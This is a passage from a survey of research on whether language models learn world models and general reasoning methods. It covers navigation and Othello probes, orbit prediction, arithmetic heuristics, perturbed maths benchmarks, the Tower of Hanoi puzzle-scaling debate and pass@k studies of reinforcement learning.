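A system can predict next steps correctly and still have a poor model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions may allow the same moves now and differ only in which moves are legal hundreds of turns later.

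Their main experiment therefore tested whole continuations. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some networks learned from shortest paths and others from random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible.

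The state of a journey is the current intersection together with the destination. How the taxi got there doesn't matter. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. This gives two tests:

- Compression takes two routes that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after one route and check that it also allows them after the other, where a continuation is allowed if every turn has a probability above 1%. A single mismatch counts as a failure.
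- Distinction takes two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are then legal after the first route but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the network allows after the first and rejects after the second.

They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, so that it had to find its way from the new position. They ran the same tests on Othello-GPT and on a version trained on championship games. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns show the share of routes or games that stayed legal at each rate of detours per move.

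| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Taxi, random walks | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 27 | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

The shortest-path network was extremely brittle. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, 69% of its routes stayed legal. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, and about two thirds of journeys that long would have no detour at all, which suggests that a single detour usually ruined the route. Yet a linear probe could read the current intersection from this network's activity 91% of the time, so a successful probe is weak evidence that a network has a usable map.

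The recall score may be unfairly low. Training only on efficient routes should lead a network to give legal but inefficient turns a low probability, and the recall test counts this as an error even if the network has a perfect map. The detour results don't have this problem, because any legal route to the destination counted as a success.

The training data mattered more than the task. Random walks and random games include situations that efficient drivers and expert players avoid, and the networks trained on them coped well with detours. These networks also had far more data, with 91 million random walks compared with 2.9 million shortest paths. But quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because a third taxi network, trained on 31 million near-shortest paths chosen to imitate traffic conditions, passed only 5% of the compression tests.

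Even the random-walk network did not recover Manhattan's street map. Vafa and colleagues had it write 6,400 routes and drew the map these implied, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they instead used routes from the true map, with random errors added at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. Occasional random errors in following a correct map therefore do not explain the network's mistakes.

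They found a similar pattern in the language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about seating three people in three chairs when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But it passed only 21% of compression tests, in which two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible and GPT-4 had to judge whether further clues were consistent with those arrangements.

### Orbits without Newton's law

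A network could also have a good internal model that it uses only for its own predictions. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

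The planets moved under Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned to predict orbits by computing forces, a little fine-tuning should be enough to make it output them. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, its predictions of the rest were poor.

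They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 two-body systems. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. In five samples of test data, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

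Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion, because a search for a short formula will return something arbitrary if the predictions are mostly noise. In either case, the network had not learned forces in a form that fine-tuning could easily bring out.

The researchers accounted for the fact that a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, which the force depends on. In the test on our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the masses dropped out. In the larger test, they gave the network two force values from every test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and still got a wrong law.

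The force test is one example of a more general method, the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the examples leave many possible. In Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 positions with these labels. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured two quantities on other positions:

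R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

Both scores are scaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that relies on the board should score well on both, because different orders of moves that reach the same board should get the same label. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained one, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures training on Othello had not made the network rely more on the board.

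The network tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Its D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. This makes sense, because its training rewarded it only for predicting the next move. Li and colleagues had found that the board was harder to read from the last layer of their network than from the one before (4.6% error versus 1.7%). Fine-tuning may therefore rely mostly on information about legal moves, even though earlier layers encode the state of the board.

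Training on Othello still helped with other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. The inductive-bias probe is a stricter test because it measures how the network generalises from very few examples.

### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that design choices explain the failure on orbits. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as an arbitrary token, so its input did not indicate which bins were close together in space. Linear probes of its token representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise for computing distances.

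A new network took the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors built up as it predicted further ahead, and its predictions sometimes sent a planet into the sun, but adding noise to the training inputs largely fixed this. The network predicted orbits better than one that used bins, but it still did not represent forces precisely.

That changed when they let the network see only the last two positions. For a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

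x_next = 2x_now − x_previous − GM · Δt² · x_now / r³,

where x is the planet's position relative to the sun, r is its distance from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the sun. A network that sees two positions has little choice but to compute something like the third term. One that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

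| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The ellipse is a real rule that holds for every orbit in the training data, so calling it a failure to generalise seems too harsh. Fitting an ellipse even gave better long-range predictions, because using many points averages out noise. But the ellipse fails in cases where Newton's laws still work, such as when several heavy bodies pull on one another. The training data fit both the ellipse and Newton's laws, just as they fit both reversing strings and swapping their end letters, and the network learned a rule the experimenters hadn't intended. Hiding the older positions stopped the network from fitting an ellipse, much as separate contexts stopped the recursive models in the previous section from using shortcuts.

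Liu and colleagues have not shown that the force-based network would pass the original test. They used linear probes to read forces from the network and did not fine-tune it to output them. Every orbit in their data had the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which made the force easier to compute. They suggest that only the force-based network would generalise to radically new situations, but they did not test this.

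### Arithmetic from many small rules

Language models trained on ordinary text also have to learn hidden processes, and arithmetic is one that researchers can check exactly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of a model's activity with activity from a different sum to see which parts affected the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

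The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a simple rule. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but their combined effects give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", which they distinguish from both a robust algorithm and memorised answers.

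The neurons also affected accuracy where the rules predicted. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public training checkpoints, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

These heuristics were the main mechanism from the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, and training gradually refined them. There was no sign of a general rule replacing them, unlike in the small network that learned modular addition. However, the four models treat numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method.

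### Tracing steps through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They mapped which features influenced which others on a given prompt, and tested the map by changing activity in the original model.

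For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the map showed Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate step of identifying the state, although it also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

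For 36 + 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not what the tracing had found.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic prompts. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it did by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Because the model applies the same rule to sums, tables and citations, the rule is general across domains, even though it covers only the last digit.

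The method also revealed some planning. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model often had active features for the line's last word, such as "rabbit", and these features influenced the words before it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence against the view that next-token predictors can look only one token ahead.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the maps captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples show that a language model can chain facts and reuse a rule in new settings, but they don't show how often it does.

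### When heuristics amount to a method

Enough heuristics can match a general method if the number of cases is limited. Othello has only 64 squares, and a move is legal if it traps discs along at least one of eight directions, so a fixed set of local rules can cover every position. Nikankin and colleagues cite work that found many such heuristics in an Othello network, and agree that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably. These heuristics are compatible with the internal board, since the network could use local rules both to update the board and to read moves from it.

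Numbers can be any length, so a general method of addition has to work at every length. The school method also relies on memorised facts, the 100 sums of two single digits, but it is general because it applies them to every column and carries any ten to the next. Claude 3.5 Haiku had much the same table but combined it with an estimate of the whole sum. That works only if the estimate is off by less than 5, since otherwise more than one number within the margin of error may have the right last digit. An estimate this good is easy for 36 + 59, but for two 20-digit numbers it would have to be accurate to about 20 digits. The model could still add long numbers by writing out one column at a time, since each step needs only the table and a carry.

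The two kinds of solution also fail differently. Someone who uses the school method may slip more often on longer sums, but has no reason to find 226 − 68 harder than 227 − 68. With a bag of heuristics, accuracy can vary between sums of the same size, depending on how strongly the relevant neurons respond. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B had heuristics for the sums it got wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to those sums than to the ones it got right, but their combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker.

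## Familiar problems with the wording or the size changed

If a model solves problems with a bag of heuristics, it should sometimes succeed on one problem and fail on another that is no harder. Researchers look for such failures in trained models by altering problems that the models solve. Some change the rules, wording or numbers while trying to keep the difficulty the same, and others keep the rules but make the problem bigger. Many of the scores from 2023 to 2025 are now out of date, but people still disagree about what scores like these mean.

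### Base 9 and rearranged chess pieces

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks, most of which GPT-4 did well, and changed an assumption behind each one to make what they call counterfactual tasks. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to other bases. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63. In the last column, 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. Someone who knows the column method only has to change the number at which they carry.

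A model might fail only because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To check, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each altered task, such as which number follows a given one in that base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent when they told it to work step by step.

| Task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
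| Two-digit sums | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Two-digit sums, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Four-digit sums | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

GPT-4 mostly understood number bases other than 10 but often couldn't add in them. It did better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests that its skill depended on how often a base appeared in its training data.

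But the worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% without changing any of its parameters, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. It hadn't applied this reliably when it was told only the name of the base.

When GPT-4 judged whether four-move chess openings were legal, it was right 87.8% of the time with the normal starting position but only 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped. Guessing would give 50%. It answered every question about the new starting squares correctly. Its accuracy fell less on other tasks. On logic problems rewritten so that their premises contradicted common sense, it fell from 98.8% to 82.7%.

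Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist in these models. They also admit that the altered tasks may be somewhat harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. This extra work could explain a small drop, but hardly a fall from 98% to 39%.

### School mathematics with an irrelevant clause

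GSM8K is a popular set of over 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made templates with extra clauses that lengthen the calculation, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table gives accuracy in percent for four of them.

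| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models do worse with new names and numbers partly because some of the original questions had leaked into their training data. However, these drops may be due to chance. A model that would get 90% of all such questions right will usually score anywhere from 84 to 96% on a random hundred. The original statistical test treated the score on the original questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues proposed a test that allows for this variation, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under it. Of the 25 models, 21 did better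 on the original questions, but their results are not independent evidence because all the models answered the same questions.

The drops caused by an irrelevant clause are far too large for this objection to apply. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, with the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct bill is $291, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90.

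Mirzadeh and colleagues take such mistakes as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The models do seem to have turned phrases into operations because similar phrases usually call for those operations in school problems. But some of the altered questions are awkward. One asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins if the buyers intend to give away three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, although a careful reader might wonder why the question makes the comparison conditional on it. The inflation example is stronger evidence of an error because its wording is not ambiguous in this way.

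Letting models write and run code doesn't solve this problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method that answers by writing a program was less robust on GSM-Symbolic than reasoning in ordinary written steps. If the model misunderstands the question, running the code without error still gives the result of the wrong calculation.

### Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues tested models on a two-sentence problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The 2024 version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland*, reported a "complete reasoning breakdown" in the best models of the time. The final version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), makes the milder claim that models can reason correctly on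 this problem but don't do so robustly.

They tried four pairs of values for N and M, with at least 30 attempts at each. GPT-4o had the best average, 59%, and most models scored below 40%. Results also differed widely between pairs. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair and almost always wrong with another. These differences are harder to dismiss than a low average, because the problem is equally difficult with any of the pairs for someone who sees its structure.

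Control questions about the same family rule out simpler explanations. Models could say how many brothers Alice's sister has and how many siblings Alice has. They could also count the girls in the family, which has the same answer as the original question. So they could handle each part of the problem but failed to combine them reliably.

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the problem became public. The model scored close to 100% on the original and on a version that replaced Alice with Bob, but it did much worse on a similar version that mentioned both. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem and got the same pattern. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, but the test doesn't show that it does, and a month is not much time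 for a problem to spread and enter a model's training data.

They tested reasoning models on versions less likely to have leaked, including one about friends instead of siblings. The table compares the models' accuracy (in percent) on the friends version and on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
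| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 0.3 |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 52.9 |

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones. Even the largest ordinary models, including DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, averaged below 20% over three versions of the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70% and varied little between pairs of numbers, though leakage might have helped them. R1 still did well with some numbers and poorly with others.

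The 0.3% score is the strangest result. The model that scored it and s1.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters and come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so size can't explain why the first nearly always fails and the second usually succeeds. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that when ordinary models did badly on the original problem, they tended to settle on the same wrong answer, so asking such a model many times and taking its most common answer would not help.

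### Newer models on altered problems

Later models handle many of these changes well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, collapsed when given distracting context.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper calls an anomaly. Accuracy also fell a lot for open-weight models. All the models handled word substitutions fairly well, and the open-weight models had the most trouble with distorted syntax and visually encoded text. Some of that trouble probably comes from reading the problem, since someone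 good at mathematics may still struggle to read a question in an odd layout.

Stronger models can still fail after a well-chosen change. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of olympiad problems on which frontier models lost accuracy after the organisers renamed variables, added irrelevant information or made similar changes. Because these examples were selected, they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. Such tests also reveal little about the cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) notes that most studies of irrelevant clauses have measured the failure in models' answers without locating it inside the models.

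### Four puzzles that grow

A correct method for reversing words or adding numbers works at any size, so researchers also test models by enlarging a familiar problem. The best-known case is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg and moving one disk at a time. A larger disk may never rest on a smaller one.
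- Checker jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with a single empty space, by sliding forwards or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- River crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern by moving only the top block of a stack.

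The number of moves grows much faster in the Tower of Hanoi than in checker jumping. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk, then puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Checker jumping with n checkers of each colour takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four of each.

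The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

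Two further results seemed to count against the reasoning models. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

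### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One objection was that some solutions were longer than the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

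The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models end their answers before reaching it. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to keep the answer short. This may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves made before the model stops, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255.

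Lawsen's objection was right about the larger river-crossing puzzles. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original paper counted these cases as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only smaller groups. They point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes just 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In the few trials Lawsen ran, they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that models can state the method even if they can't carry out all 32,767 moves. The correct programs are weak evidence that the models worked the method out themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and their training data probably contains the program many times.

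Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. This removed answer length as a problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns had trouble from four disks, which take only 15 moves. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

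On river crossings, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The solution takes nearly 200 crossings but little planning, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model also had little difficulty with up to three pairs and a boat for two, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs in the Apple study. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, and a model can fail at finding a plan or, separately, at carrying it out.

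### How small errors add up

Even a model that rarely makes mistakes has difficulty carrying out a long plan. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, then the chance that all t moves are right is pᵗ. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
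| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right solves most five-disk puzzles but almost no ten-disk ones. On a graph of complete solutions, this looks like a sudden collapse, but the model applies the rule equally well at every size. So a score of zero on large puzzles doesn't show that a model doesn't reason or doesn't know the method.

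Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% success rate, the task length H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% would barely gain on a test of single steps, but it could complete tasks ten times as long.

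To measure execution without requiring planning or outside knowledge, they gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named words one at a time. The model had to look up each number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right. Yet when the models had to answer immediately, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs.

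Models became less accurate as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula's assumption that errors are independent. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy at step 100 was lower than at the start, so length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. This makes sense for a network trained to continue text, because more mistakes are likely to follow in a text that is already full of them. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not.

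Reasoning models could also complete many more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3, without a chain of thought, failed at even four additions, while R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues argue that the Apple results also reflect failures of execution, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. This would explain why supplying the algorithm made no difference, as a model that already has the plan gains nothing from being given it.

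*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that memorised solutions would be useless. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors add up.

Shojaee and colleagues had tested a related explanation, that models fail because they pick each token partly at random. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause, but accumulating errors still could be, because a model's most likely token can also be wrong.

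Accumulated slips don't explain every failure, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed error rate. Its failure on the three-pair river crossing is even harder to explain by slips, because a model making independent errors would have to get almost a quarter of its moves wrong to fail at least 95% of the time on an 11-move puzzle. More likely, the model never found a workable plan. The two copies of Gemini that went back and forth with four disks had probably lost track of the plan.

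Slips and failures of planning need different remedies. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three attempts at each move reduces the error rate to about three in a million. The chance of solving the puzzle with ten disks then rises from 36% to 99.7%. Voting wouldn't help with the Alice problem, where a model may give the same wrong answer most of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models, called MAKER, that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without error. This shows that the accuracy of a single run doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a task language models can carry out, though MAKER combines models with error checks and is not one model reasoning alone.

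Running code is another remedy for slips. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that frontier models without tools still collapse on problems that need many dependent steps, and that letting them run code largely prevents this. But running code made results worse on the reworded school problems. It removes errors in carrying out a calculation, but not in deciding what to calculate. Shojaee and colleagues object that giving a model tools reveals nothing about its own reasoning. That objection is fair if the program is familiar, as it is for the Tower of Hanoi, but less so if the model has to work out a new one.

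Newer models also go further without such help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them up to level five or six, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between levels one and three on the more demanding ones. Every model eventually failed as the difficulty rose. They failed latest on the Tower of Hanoi, which repeats one simple pattern, and sooner on puzzles with many constraints or many possible moves.

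### Leaked tests and missing human scores

Leakage can distort these tests in both directions. If the original questions were in a model's training data, its score on them is too high, and part of any drop on the altered versions comes from memorisation. But the score on the altered versions still measures what the model can do with new questions. Gemma 2 9B may have memorised some of GSM8K, but it also correctly answered 79% of questions with new names and numbers. An altered test can also leak once it is public, and later models may do well on it without having become more general. Generating fresh numbers only partly protects against this, because a model can learn a problem's template. The fine-tuned Llama model learned the template of the Alice problem and still failed on a closely related problem.

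Testing a model on a larger version of a puzzle helps rule out a memorised answer, but the model may still be using a memorised method. Disguising the puzzle helps rule that out too. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro performed well on block-stacking problems even when they were disguised. The length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps needed, as expected if it was working through the steps in order. These results are better evidence of a general method than success on the familiar version.

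Comparisons with people rest mostly on assumption. Mirzadeh and colleagues would not expect a schoolchild who understands mathematics to be confused by a change of names, and Nezhurina and colleagues think adults and perhaps even children can easily solve the Alice problem. Both claims are plausible, but human scores on the same questions would make the case much stronger, especially for the questions with irrelevant clauses, which might mislead people too. Such scores matter even more for the long puzzles, because few people could write out 1,023 moves without a slip, and one slip wouldn't show that they can't reason.

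Wu and colleagues suggest that people may also do worse under unfamiliar rules when rushed, but not when they have ample time to think and revise. Their prompts gave GPT-4 little opportunity to do this. Reasoning models have that opportunity, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 did so much better than DeepSeek-V3 on the Alice problems.

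## Equations over strings: whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning strategies

Reasoning models solve many problems that their base models usually get wrong. One explanation is that reinforcement learning teaches them new ways to reason. Another is that the base model could already find the same solutions occasionally, and training only makes them more likely. If the second explanation is right, the model's reasoning would still have the limits of the strategies it learned in pretraining, which would restrict how general it can become.

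### Counting solved problems with pass@k

Both sides of this dispute rely on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Suppose model A has a 2% chance on every problem, while model B always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest.

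| Attempts | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% | 99% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

B is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but A overtakes it after 114 attempts because A can occasionally solve the problems that B never solves.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256,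 the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. They conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did raise the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

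A smaller test gave a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

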